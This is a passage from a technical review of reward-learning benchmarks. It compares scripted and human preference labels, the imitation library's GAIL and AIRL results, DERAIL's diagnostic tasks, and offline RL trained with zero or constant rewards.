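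Yuan and colleagues also tested five Atari games and three driving tasks, again with three seeds each. They reported game scores for Atari and success rates for driving.

| Task | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78 | 62 ± 8 | 65 ± 11 |
| Breakout | 80 | 3 ± 1 | 34 ± 11 |
| Enduro | 197 | 190 ± 8 | 192 ± 8 |
| Pong | 14.5 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 11,013 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |
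| Cruising on a straight road | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Avoiding cars that cut in | 85% | 81% | 80% |
| Left turn | 53% | 52% | 70% |

The paper reports that crowd labels consistently beat scripted labels on Atari. The averages support this, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the differences are much smaller than the variation between runs. Crowd labels are clearly better only in Breakout, and probably better in Qbert. The researchers suggest that people notice details that the score leaves out. This seems plausible for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. The clips last two seconds, and in many of them the player probably breaks no bricks. A script that adds up points would score those clips equally, but a person can see that in one of them the player is about to miss the ball.

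The Qbert result is the opposite of the 2017 result. The later workers were strongly advised to play each game for at least ten minutes before judging it, which may have made short clips less confusing. But the later agent also had recordings of a fairly competent player to learn from, whereas the 2017 agent had to learn by playing, so the workers' preparation may not explain the difference.

The left turn shows most clearly how people's labels can be better than a script's. The true reward for driving gives points for distance travelled and subtracts 40 for a collision, along with six smaller terms. Suppose one car drives 50 metres and then hits the car in front, while another moves only five metres because it waits behind the car in front. If each metre is worth one point and the smaller terms cancel out, the first car gets 50 − 40 = 10 and the second gets 5, so a scripted teacher labels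 the crash as better. Under the workers' rules, the car that waited is better. Yuan and colleagues show a similar case, where the agent trained on the true reward hits the vehicle ahead and the agent trained on crowd labels stops for it.

The scoring may also explain part of the difference between the two sets of results. The driving tasks use success rate as the score, and the workers' rules put reaching the finish and avoiding collisions first. D4RL uses the true reward itself, which favours the scripted teacher.

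### Ten human labels at a time

The most recent comparison uses far fewer labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces VOTP, a method that needs only ten labelled pairs of clips. A video model, pretrained mostly on clips of everyday human activity, converts each clip into a list of numbers. VOTP then uses optimal transport to match unlabelled clips to labelled ones so that the total distance between their lists is as small as possible. If one unlabelled clip closely matches clips the teacher preferred and another matches clips the teacher rejected, VOTP labels the first as better. It evaluates 10,000 extra pairs for walking tasks and 50,000 for robot-arm tasks, and keeps the labels with the highest confidence.

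The table compares ten scripted labels with ten human ones. All results use IQL with five seeds. The first three rows are D4RL scores and the others are success rates in Meta-World.

| Dataset | Scripted | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.7 ± 6.0 | 109.3 ± 1.7 | +3.6 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 66.3 ± 5.6 | 59.4 ± 8.8 | −6.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.1 ± 2.2 | 90.8 ± 7.0 | −17.3 |
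| Door Open | 84.0 ± 8.4 | 85.6 ± 8.6 | +1.6 |
| Drawer Open | 71.2 ± 11.7 | 70.4 ± 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Plate Slide | 57.6 ± 5.4 | 55.9 ± 11.3 | −1.7 |
| Sweep Into | 57.6 ± 5.4 | 56.8 ± 11.3 | −0.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | −3.1 |

The table and its accompanying text have two minor errors. The text refers to six datasets, although there are seven, and the table gives identical scripted results for Plate Slide and Sweep Into, including a standard deviation of 5.4. The paper's main results give Sweep Into the same average but a standard deviation of 7.4, so the average is probably right and the 5.4 is probably a copying mistake.

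Most of the average gap comes from one dataset, the medium-expert walker, which mixes recordings of an expert and a partly trained robot. Without it, the averages are 73.7 and 72.9. Luu and colleagues describe the drop on the walker tasks as slight, but 17 points is about five times the standard error. On the same dataset, an agent given a reward of zero everywhere scored 100.7, which is higher than the score with human labels.

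Human judgement in general does not explain the drop, since Yuan and colleagues scored 109.4 with 2,000 crowd labels on the same kind of recordings, using IQL and the plain network, compared with 109.8 for scripted labels. With only ten answers, a few unlucky ones may do a lot of damage. VOTP could also spread a mistake, since each answer influences thousands of generated labels. The reported deviations cover variation between training seeds, so they give little idea of how the score would change with ten answers from somebody else.

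The small gaps on the other datasets are also weaker evidence than they appear. If people and the script disagree on 10% of pairs, there is a 35% chance that they agree on all ten pairs they label. Both versions of the experiment would then have started from identical labels, and the remaining difference would be noise. Luu and colleagues do not report how many of the ten answers differed, though this number would be the easiest to collect and perhaps the most useful. Even when a few answers differ, the video model supplies nearly all the labels in both versions.

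Luu and colleagues left an eighth dataset, recordings of the partly trained hopper, out of the comparison, and including it could have changed the result. They used human labels for it even in their main experiments, because scripted labels remained ineffective with every method they tried, "even when provided in large quantities". The averages therefore omit the case where scripted labels seem to have done worst. The plain network in *Uni-RLHF* also did better with crowd labels on the equivalent recordings. One possible reason is that people also consider what will happen after a clip ends, and can see when a hopper is about to fall.

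### How researchers run human trials

The details of a human trial can make people's labels look more like a script's, or make it hard to tell whether they are. *Residual Reward Models* tests a method that starts from a rough, hand-written reward and uses preferences to learn a correction. In its human trial, five volunteers answered 400 queries about a simulated robot arm opening a window, and the researchers ran five seeds. The method learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often.

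However, the volunteers saw each segment's cumulative reward above the video. The researchers describe this as a soft reference and point out that people don't judge by return alone. They don't say whether the number was the true reward or the learned one. If it was the true reward, a volunteer could match the oracle perfectly by picking the larger number without watching the clips. If it was the learned reward, volunteers might have tended to confirm the network's existing estimates. Either way, we can't tell how much of the result came from the volunteers' own judgement. It would have helped to hide the numbers from some volunteers, or to report how often volunteers chose the segment with the lower number.

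The volunteers were also told to avoid ties. This gives the method a definite answer every time, but people have to invent a preference when two clips look equally good to them. Results with B-Pref's Equal teacher suggest that tie labels can be useful, so forced choices may have made the task harder for both methods.

The window task had no scripted run, so the reason for PEBBLE's poor performance is unclear. In the paper's experiments with a scripted teacher on other arm tasks, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% when it received only five answers every 5,000 steps, or 500 over the whole run, so it might have struggled with 400 answers from any source. The paper also tested two kinds of scripted error on Button Press. With answers from the Stoc teacher, PEBBLE succeeded 72% of the time and the new method, with its hand-written starting reward, 98%. With 10% of answers reversed, another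 baseline, MRN, succeeded 16% of the time and a version with the same starting reward 99%. These results don't explain PEBBLE's performance on the window task either, because without agreement rates from that trial there is no way to know which kind of scripted error, if either, the volunteers' answers resembled.

Results also depend on who answers the queries. Researchers who label their own clips, as one did for the 2017 paper, know what the method needs and what counts as success. They may also have watched hundreds of similar clips. Their labels are a sensible way to check that a system works, but they are close to a best case for human feedback. VOTP's arm labels are a better test in this respect, because they came from four people without a robotics background. The walker labels came from *Preference Transformer*, so comparing the walking and arm tasks also means comparing two groups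 of people.

Selecting the best labellers afterwards can also make results too optimistic. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which trains agents on people's feedback, compares all 50 of its evaluators with the top 15. Reporting both groups is good practice because readers can see how much the selection matters. Results from the top group alone would be hard to interpret if people were ranked by how well their agents performed. If all 50 people were equally good and their agents' scores differed only by luck, with a standard deviation of ten points, the top 15 would still average about 12 points above the whole group.

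Some methods also need answers that only a script could give. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for several teachers who weigh goals such as speed, jump height and energy use differently. Each query uses a new set of weights close to the teacher's own, and the teacher must choose the better clip under those weights. Varying the weights helps the method learn a separate reward for each goal, because labels under one fixed set give information about only one combination of goals. But a person would have to decide which clip is better if speed counts for 62%, height for 27% and energy for 11%, and then answer the next query with slightly different percentages. Adikari and colleagues report that an ordinary reward network without these weights also finds effective compromises, and people could plausibly supply labels for that version.

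All these comparisons between people and scripts are limited to tasks that have a formula, which are also the tasks where people are most likely to agree with one. Yuan and colleagues also collected labels on how human-like a simulated robot's walk looked, a quality that comparisons with scripted labels have to leave out. They then showed five people three clips from the trained agent. All five picked the clip intended to be most human-like, though one person misidentified the least human-like clip.

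### Scripted labels as a cheap screen

Scripted labels are a fairly strong choice for discarding bad methods before paying people to label, if that is the only aim. They require only computing time, and average gaps of three or four points are small compared with many differences between methods.

Benchmarks are mainly used to rank methods, though, and a small average gap doesn't guarantee the same ranking. In Uni-RLHF's AntMaze and Adroit tasks, IQL came first, CQL second and TD3BC third with both kinds of label and both networks. In the walking, running and hopping tasks, the top of the ranking changed with the labels. With the plain network, TD3BC narrowly beat IQL on scripted labels but lost to it by 21 points on crowd labels. With the transformer, IQL came first on scripted labels and TD3BC on crowd labels.

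The choice of reward network for TD3BC is a more practical example. With scripted labels, the plain network beat the transformer on seven of the nine datasets and by 11 points on average. With crowd labels, the transformer won on seven of the nine, by 20 points on average. A researcher who chose the network using scripted labels and then trained it on crowd labels would have picked the wrong one. The exact gaps are unreliable because each result comes from three seeds and some deviations are very large, but a reversal this large is hard to dismiss as noise.

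Findings about how to choose queries may not fully hold when people give the labels either. B-Pref's scripted experiments favoured both disagreement and entropy sampling. Yuan and colleagues tried both with 100 crowd labels on the partly trained hopper. Disagreement sampling scored 63, but entropy sampling scored only 45, close to the 43 for random sampling. They report a similar test on AntMaze, but two of its three results match, to two decimal places, those printed elsewhere in the paper for a different experiment. It therefore seems safer to ignore that test.

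Screening methods with scripted labels can also reject ones that would have worked with human labels. On Breakout, one method scored 3 with scripted labels and 34 with crowd labels, so a researcher who tested it only with scripted labels would probably have given up on it. The 2017 Ant result and VOTP's partly trained hopper are similar cases. This is most likely to happen when the true reward is sparse or short-sighted, because a person watching a clip can then see progress that the formula doesn't reward.

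However, the small gaps come from human labels collected under favourable conditions. Uni-RLHF's workers followed detailed rules, and their labels had to agree with experts' labels. Many of the tasks also have goals that a stranger can judge at a glance, such as whether a drawer is open. Someone training a robot at home would have one labeller and no expert answers to check against. Comparing filtered and unfiltered labels from the same people would tell us most about this situation. Uni-RLHF did this only for label accuracy on one driving task and did not compare agents trained on the two sets of labels.

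In such a study, five people could each label a separate 1,000-query Walker-walk run in less than six hours of labelling in total. If a script answered the same queries, the researchers could report how often each person disagreed with the true reward and how large the reward gap was when they did. If they also trained a matching run on the scripted answers for each person, they could begin to separate differences between people from differences between seeds.

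## The demonstration environments of the imitation library

Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations instead of answers about preferences, but in benchmarks a program usually supplies the demonstrations too. Researchers train an agent on a task's true reward, record its behaviour, and give the recordings to the method they want to test. The imitation library, whose scripted preference teacher came up earlier, includes algorithms, tasks and published scores, which makes it a good example for examining what such tests measure.

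### Seven algorithms and five altered robots

In their paper on the library, Gleave and colleagues list three algorithms that infer a reward from demonstrations. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning works only on small tasks with a countable set of states. A simple baseline estimates how common each kind of behaviour is in the demonstrations and rewards the common kinds. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains neural networks and can handle simulated robots.

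Three more algorithms aim to produce a policy. Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, without learning a reward. DAgger lets the learner act, then asks the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a kind of reward, but only to train the policy. The seventh algorithm is the preference-based method of Christiano and colleagues. The imitation library's README now lists an eighth, soft Q imitation learning.

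The library's robot tasks come from seals, which adapts five standard tasks from Gym, a widely used collection of reinforcement learning environments. In these tasks, simulated robots called Ant, Half Cheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker have to move forward. In their adaptation, Gleave and colleagues always include the robot's position in what the learner observes, because the true reward depends on how far the robot moves and the learner needs the position to reproduce that reward. They also keep episodes of Ant, Hopper and Walker from ending early when the robot falls over. Half Cheetah and Swimmer episodes never ended early.

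The *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications* (seals) also hides the score in Atari games, because a learner could otherwise read its reward from the screen.

### How GAIL and AIRL work

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) pointed out that researchers judged many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms by the actions they produced, and asked why anyone should then learn a reward. They proved that inferring a reward and training an agent on it amounts to making the agent take each action in each state about as often as the expert does. GAIL trains the agent to match these frequencies directly. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a single state-action pair came from the expert. The agent receives a reward of −ln(1 − D), which rises with D, and the two networks train in turn. If the expert spends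 3% of its time taking a certain action in a certain state and the agent spends 1%, the ideal D is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 and the reward is 1.39, so the agent learns to do this more often. Once all the frequencies match, D is 0.5 everywhere and every action earns 0.69.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this makes GAIL's finished discriminator useless as a reward. Their method, AIRL, builds a reward into the discriminator:

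D = exp f / (exp f + π), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here π is the probability that the agent's policy gives to the action, s is the current state, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount on future rewards, and g is the learned reward. Because π appears in the formula, f does not flatten out when the agent matches the expert. The two h terms absorb shaping, in which bonuses for approaching good states are cancelled by equal penalties for leaving them. Shaping doesn't change the best behaviour in the original task, but it can mislead an agent if the environment changes. Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are suitably connected. In their experiments, AIRL performed about as well as GAIL on ordinary imitation tasks, and far better when the environment changed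 and an agent had to learn again from the learned reward.

### When the end of an episode gives away the reward

In Gym's original Hopper, an episode ends as soon as the one-legged robot falls. This speeds up ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent doesn't spend time lying on the ground. But whoever wrote the rule knew that falling is bad, and the learner gets some of that knowledge from the rule.

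imitation's documentation gives two extreme examples. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and the episode ends when the pole falls. Any positive constant reward is enough to teach the task, because the agent earns more the longer the pole stays up. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any negative constant will do, because the agent loses less by getting there sooner. A reward-learning method therefore has to learn only the sign of the reward. If it chose the sign by tossing a coin, it would solve each task half of the time.

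Some methods use a formula that fixes the sign of the reward in advance. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined the common ways of turning the discriminator's output, D, into a reward. The table gives the reward per step for three values of D.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Effect on episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D), used in GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | always positive, so the agent prolongs them |
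| ln D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | always negative, so the agent shortens them |
| ln D − ln(1 − D), used in AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | mostly negative early in training, when the agent is easy to tell from the expert |

Kostrikov and colleagues ran GAIL on Hopper with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so every step earned a reward of 0.69. GAIL also ends up with this constant reward when it works perfectly. The agent saw no demonstrations and learned no reward, yet it reached a return of about 1,000, a third of the expert's, and beat behavioural cloning. The true reward in Gym's Hopper includes one point per step for staying upright, and episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still would get about the same score.

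The same bias does harm when the task is to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal, which ends the episode. Suppose the agent takes a detour, returning once from the second state to the first. An ideal discriminator assigns a D of 1/2 to the first move and 2/3 to the final move, which give rewards of 0.69 and 1.10. The backward move earns nothing because the expert never makes it. With a discount of 0.99, the direct route totals 1.78 and the detour 2.44, so maximising reward favours the detour.

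Kostrikov and colleagues saw this failure with human demonstrations too. People wearing virtual-reality headsets steered a simulated robot arm to reach a block or push one block next to another. An agent trained with GAIL's usual reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks in seals, reduces the problem to two tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−. In both, the agent can alternate between two states for up to ten steps, or move from the second state to a third, which ends the episode. Each step earns 1 in EarlyTerm+ and loses 1 in EarlyTerm−, so an agent that stays as long as possible gets 10 or −10, and one that leaves at the first opportunity gets 2 or −2. An agent that acts at random lasts 3.9 steps on average. On a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the expert, always staying scores 1 on EarlyTerm+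 and −3.3 on EarlyTerm−, while always leaving scores −0.3 on EarlyTerm+ and 1 on EarlyTerm−.

Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL on both tasks. Two of them, including the imitation library's own, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than a random policy on EarlyTerm−. The third did the opposite. A researcher who ran only one task would have concluded that some implementations worked perfectly and others were broken.

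The preference-based method's results varied widely from run to run because the implementation compares segments of equal length, which all have the same total reward in these tasks. The answers therefore contain no information, and the network keeps its initial reward. The agent stays if that reward happens to be positive, so the outcome is determined by the arbitrary zero point of a reward learned from comparisons, discussed earlier.

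Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by treating the end of an episode as an "absorbing" state, which the agent never leaves, and learning a reward for it. They add a number to the observation that is 1 in this state and 0 otherwise. If the expert never falls, the discriminator learns that the absorbing state is unlike the expert's behavior, and the agent avoids it. If the expert finishes quickly, the recordings include the absorbing state, and the agent heads for it. With this correction, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks from the human demonstrations.

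*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) confirmed the effect in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. In half of the study's ten tasks, episodes varied in length and longer ones usually meant better behaviour. On these tasks, the always-positive reward did much better than the other rewards without the correction, but lost this advantage with it.

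The correction removes the bias but not the information leak. In Hopper, the added number is 1 only after the robot has fallen, so the learner doesn't have to work out from the robot's joint angles what a fall looks like. According to imitation's documentation, the correction merely lets every algorithm exploit the leak equally well. Fixing the episode length removes the leak. After a fall, the robot lies on the ground for the remaining steps, nothing marks those steps, and the learner has to infer from the demonstrations that they are bad.

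For this reason, the library by default stops with an error when someone tries to train GAIL, AIRL or the preference-based method on a task with variable-length episodes. Behavioural cloning and DAgger are exempt because they learn from single steps. Users can override the check, and the documentation describes some cases where this is acceptable. For example, if a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends when the robot falls over, the leak reveals very little about how to solve the cube. Researchers should still disclose the override.

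### The library's benchmark scores

Gleave and colleagues ran four of the seven algorithms five times on each of the five altered tasks. They report average returns, which are easier to compare when converted to the library's scale, where the random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. On Ant, the random policy's return was −356, the expert's was 2,408 and AIRL's was −110, so AIRL scores (−110 + 356) / (2,408 + 356) = 0.09. The table also includes scores from imitation's *Benchmark Summary*, based on a later, undated set of ten runs per task.

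| Algorithm | Runs | Ant | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 2022 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| | later | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| DAgger | 2022 | 0.97 | 1.19 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| | later | 0.96 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GAIL | 2022 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| | later | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
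| AIRL | 2022 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| | later | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.46 |

AIRL's score rose from near-random to near-expert on Ant but fell from expert level to 0.63 on Half Cheetah. Gleave and colleagues noted in 2022 that Fu and colleagues had reported good results on a customised Ant, and that AIRL might not do well on Walker, where nobody had originally tested it. The later Ant score suggests that AIRL can also perform well on a fairly standard Ant.

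The cause of the difference is unknown. Better settings may explain it, since the release notes for imitation's first stable version list new scripts for tuning hyperparameters as well as new benchmark runs. But the tasks or the experts also changed: expert performance on Hopper was a return of 2,631 in the paper and about 204 in the later runs. A new method that beats AIRL on Ant might be an important advance if its developers compare it with the later result, or no advance at all if they compare it with the paper's result, which may come from a badly tuned baseline.

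AIRL's later runs also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.41 on Half Cheetah. The interquartile mean over all five tasks hides much of this variation, as it can in B-Pref. It is 0.92, while the ordinary mean is 0.79.

Neither set of runs includes the preference-based method, the density baseline or maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The last can't run on continuous tasks, but the other two can. The omission is a pity, because the library implements both kinds of reward learning and could be used to measure how many comparisons a method needs to match a given number of demonstrations.

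A more basic limitation is that the scores measure how well the policy imitates the expert, which gives little evidence about the quality of the learned reward. Behavioural cloning, which learns no reward, averages 0.93 in the later runs, close to GAIL's 0.94. AIRL is the only one of the four designed to produce a reusable reward, and it has the lowest average in both sets. A researcher would have to train a new agent on the learned reward to find out whether it is any good.

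A team that tuned its method on imitation scores alone would probably drop two features that make AIRL's reward useful. Orsini and colleagues found that AIRL's shaping term made little difference to imitation performance, and that including the policy's probability in the discriminator made performance significantly worse, mainly because it worked badly with SAC. They add that Fu and colleagues introduced these features to recover rewards that transfer to new environments.

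### What DERAIL's small tasks isolate

It is hard to tell why a method failed from one score on each of five robots. Freire and colleagues designed DERAIL's tasks like the small tests that programmers write for single parts of a program. Each task targets one ability or one common flaw and is as simple as possible, so it runs quickly and researchers can repeat it many times.

| Task | What the agent has to do | What the task isolates |
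|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | choose between a safe route and a gamble | handling of chance |
| EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− | stay in an episode or end it | bias about episode length |
| NoisyObs | reach the centre of a 5 × 5 grid, given its coordinates and 20 random numbers | ignoring irrelevant inputs |
| Branching | make ten correct choices in a row | exploration |
| Parabola | follow a randomly chosen curve | continuous actions |
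| LargestSum | decide which half of a list of 50 numbers has the larger sum | many inputs |
| InitShift | act from a starting point the expert never used | change between demonstration and use |
| ProcGoal | walk to a random goal on a large grid | generalising to new states |
| Sort | sort four numbers by swapping them | learning a procedure |

RiskyPath exposes a flaw in an older algorithm, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The agent can take a safe route that reaches a goal worth 1 in two steps, or a gamble that reaches it in one step half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100. The algorithm assumes that a demonstration's probability rises with its total reward, as if the expert could choose how the gamble turns out. A lucky gamble has the highest total because it reaches the goal soonest, so the algorithm can infer a reward that favours gambling. The algorithm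 did badly on this task, while the maximum causal entropy version, which accounts for chance, did well.

InitShift shows how demonstrations can mislead a learner that starts somewhere they don't cover. The agent makes two left-or-right choices on a branching path, and the expert always goes right twice to collect a reward of 2. The learner starts on the left branch, where going left earns 1 and going right loses 1. Methods that learn a reward for states and actions together tend to assign high reward to going right in any state, and they did worse than a random policy. Methods that learn a reward for states alone came closer to random. Only the preference-based method succeeded, because it compares clips of the learner's own behaviour.

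Branching has the opposite result. At each of ten points the agent chooses between two actions, and a single mistake leads to a dead end with no reward. A random policy reaches the end once in 1,024 attempts on average. Methods that learn from demonstrations can copy the path, but the preference-based method has to find it by chance, more than once, before it can learn anything from the teacher's answers.

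Behavioural cloning did as well as the expert on LargestSum and ProcGoal and nearly as well on NoisyObs, but no better than chance on Parabola and Sort. Freire and colleagues gave each demonstration-based method 500,000 steps of expert behaviour, as many as it was allowed to take itself. The robot studies above typically used four to eleven demonstrations. DERAIL can therefore reveal flaws that persist even with ample data, but it doesn't test how well a method works with scarce data.

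Different implementations of the same algorithm also produced very different results. On Parabola, the library's AIRL came close to the expert while the code released with the original AIRL paper did worse than random, though the ranking reversed on ProcGoal. One of the three GAIL implementations scored well below the other two on four tasks. Freire and colleagues left most settings at their defaults, so tuning might close some of the gaps. A paper that reports beating GAIL should still state which implementation it compared against.

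### A case study on exploration

Freire and colleagues used DERAIL to investigate why the preference-based method's results varied so much between runs. They first changed the number of irrelevant inputs in NoisyObs. The average return was higher with 50 irrelevant inputs than with 5 or 500, which is strange because they should only make a task harder.

Their explanation is that the clips come from an agent that is already pursuing the network's current estimate of the reward. Suppose the agent reaches an excellent state that no earlier clip contained. The network's estimate for this state is roughly random, so it is probably lower than the estimate for a fairly good state that earlier clips covered well. The agent learns to avoid the excellent state, the teacher never sees another clip of it, and the network's estimate stays wrong. Adding some noise makes the agent less predictable and the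 clips more varied, but too much noise hides the reward.

To test this idea, they tried three changes to the method:

- a lower learning rate for the policy, so that the agent commits itself more slowly;
- random actions 10% of the time while the agent is producing clips for comparison;
- a bonus for states and actions that are rare among the clips already compared.

All three raised the return on Branching, though the first raised it only modestly. The random actions gave the most stable results, and on every task they did about as well as the original method or substantially better. The bonus helped on Branching and LargestSum but did badly on Parabola and ProcGoal, probably because these tasks have so many states that the agent kept exploring.

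The case study is a good argument for small tasks, since a walking robot's return could not have separated the bonus's benefit from its harm. These experiments don't show whether the three changes would rank the same way on a walking robot. PEBBLE's exploration phase, described earlier, addresses a similar problem on larger tasks, but only before the first query, while the trap that Freire and colleagues describe can catch an agent at any point in training.

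### Programs as demonstrators

Nearly all the demonstrators in these tests are programs. Fu and colleagues trained their experts on the true reward and hid it from AIRL. The imitation library follows the same approach, and its documentation lists scripts that train a policy and save its behaviour as "synthetic 'expert' demonstrations". For DERAIL, Freire and colleagues calculated the exact best policy in tasks with countable states and programmed the expert by hand in the others.

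A trained expert makes inference easier, much as a scripted teacher does, because it competently pursues the same reward that the benchmark uses for scoring. By contrast, the people who demonstrated Lunar Lander for Hong and colleagues often crashed. A trained expert also chooses each action from the current state alone, as most of these algorithms assume, whereas a person may hesitate, remember what they tried a moment ago, or do the same thing differently each time.

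In *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) call the demonstrator a "teacher" rather than the usual "expert". A teacher may be a person or a program and need not be an expert. Gavenski and colleagues also complain that results are hard to compare because the field has no standard way of evaluating methods.

Orsini and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether the source of the demonstrations matters. They had both human and synthetic demonstrations for two tasks in which a simulated five-fingered hand opens a door or hammers a nail. They randomly varied more than 50 design choices and looked at which were most common among the best agents and how well each choice did when the others were reasonably well tuned.

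| Design choice | Better with synthetic demonstrations | Better with human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the agent | ln D − ln(1 − D), as in AIRL | −ln(1 − D), as in GAIL |
| What the discriminator sees | states and actions, in most tasks | states only |
| Measures against overfitting | less important | more important |
| Discriminator | larger, with a higher learning rate | smaller, with a lower learning rate |

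The last two rows suggest that a discriminator easily learns to rely on a person's quirks. For example, if a person pauses to think before grasping the hammer, a large network can learn to recognise the expert by the pause.

Orsini and colleagues suggest a mathematical reason for the first row. With an ideal discriminator, AIRL's reward makes the agent minimise a measure of difference from the expert (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) that becomes infinite if the agent visits a state the expert never visits. GAIL's reward corresponds to a measure with an upper limit (the Jensen–Shannon divergence), so the penalty for an unmatched state is limited. An agent may be able to match a similar program exactly, but it may not be able to match a person, in which case a limited penalty is safer.

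In these two tasks, however, the agent can't match the person partly because of differences in episode length, rather than human behaviour. People could end a recording when they thought they had finished, and some took more than 200 steps, while the agent's episodes always lasted exactly 200. An agent that repeats a human movement may therefore have to do it at a different speed, with different actions. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is why hiding the actions from the discriminator helped. They also point out that people may have stopped before the door was fully open, when the true reward is highest, and that some hammer recordings have such low returns that they probably show failures.

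The study is therefore strong evidence that conclusions from synthetic demonstrations can fail on a human dataset, but weaker evidence about which human traits are responsible. Orsini and colleagues hesitate to generalise from two tasks. A useful follow-up would record a trained agent that can also stop at any time. If GAIL's reward still performed better, the stopping rule would be a likely cause.

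The reversal matters in practice because a method is hard to tune without a true reward, as it is when learning from preferences. People may have to copy settings from published experiments, most of which use synthetic demonstrations. On the door and hammer tasks, the settings that looked best with synthetic demonstrations would have included the wrong reward and the wrong discriminator inputs.

*SD2AIL* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the difficulty of collecting enough expert demonstrations by using a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce more that resemble the expert's. This could help when a person has time to record only a few demonstrations, but the model might also copy that person's pauses and failures. The headline result is a return of 3,441 on Hopper, a simulated task, which is 89 points, or about 2.7%, above the previous best.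 That return measures the quality of the imitation, but it does not show whether the learned reward would be useful to another agent.

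## Tasks that can be solved with an uninformative reward

In an online task that ends early, a learner may only need to get the sign of the reward right. Some agents that learn from recordings don't need the correct sign either, because the recordings already contain good behaviour and the training algorithm keeps the agent close to them.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that trains online can try an action it is unsure about and see what happens. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. If it overestimates the value of an action that rarely appears in the dataset, it cannot discover the mistake before it is deployed. Offline algorithms therefore discourage actions that the dataset covers poorly.

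Many of them do this through pessimism. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the calculation for one such algorithm, pessimistic value iteration:

value of an action = reward + expected value of the next state − penalty.

The penalty grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. Suppose it is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the recordings show the action in that state, and suppose every reward is set to zero. Ignoring later steps, a stride that appears 10,000 times is worth −0.01 and a leap that appears once is worth −1, so the agent chooses the stride. If the recordings show a robot walking well, the agent will probably walk well too.

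Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) stays close to the data in a different way. It imitates the recorded actions, but gives each one a weight:

weight = exp[(R − V) / T],

where R is the return that followed the action in the recording, V is the average return from that state, and T is a constant. With T = 1, an action that did two points better than average has a weight of 7.4, and one that did two points worse has a weight of 0.14. If all rewards are zero, R and V are zero and every action has a weight of 1. AWR then becomes behavioural cloning, as Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, point out. A constant reward has the same effect in a task without chance, provided that all recordings have the same length. If some end early, a positive constant gives more weight to the longer ones, which may well be the better ones.

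### D4RL without its rewards

Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, assembled their datasets to compare offline algorithms, which normally have access to the true reward. Researchers in reward learning then reused the datasets by hiding the rewards. Shin and colleagues tested whether the rewards made any difference in the first place. They trained AWR and three other offline algorithms (BCQ, BEAR and CQL) on 17 of the datasets, with three seeds each. They used the true rewards, then replaced every reward with zero, then replaced every reward with the dataset's average. For AWR, they measured the loss as

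degradation = max(true − best, 0) / (true − worst) × 100%.

Here "true" is the return of the agent trained on the true reward. "Best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest returns among the average-reward agent, the zero-reward agent and a random policy.

In Maze2D, for example, the agent pushes a ball through a maze to a fixed target. In the smaller maze, AWR's return was 104.4 with the true reward, 56.5 with the average reward and 55.0 with zero reward. A random policy's return was 49.5. The degradation is (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5) = 47.9 / 54.9, or 87%.

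| Dataset (AWR) | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 | 0% |
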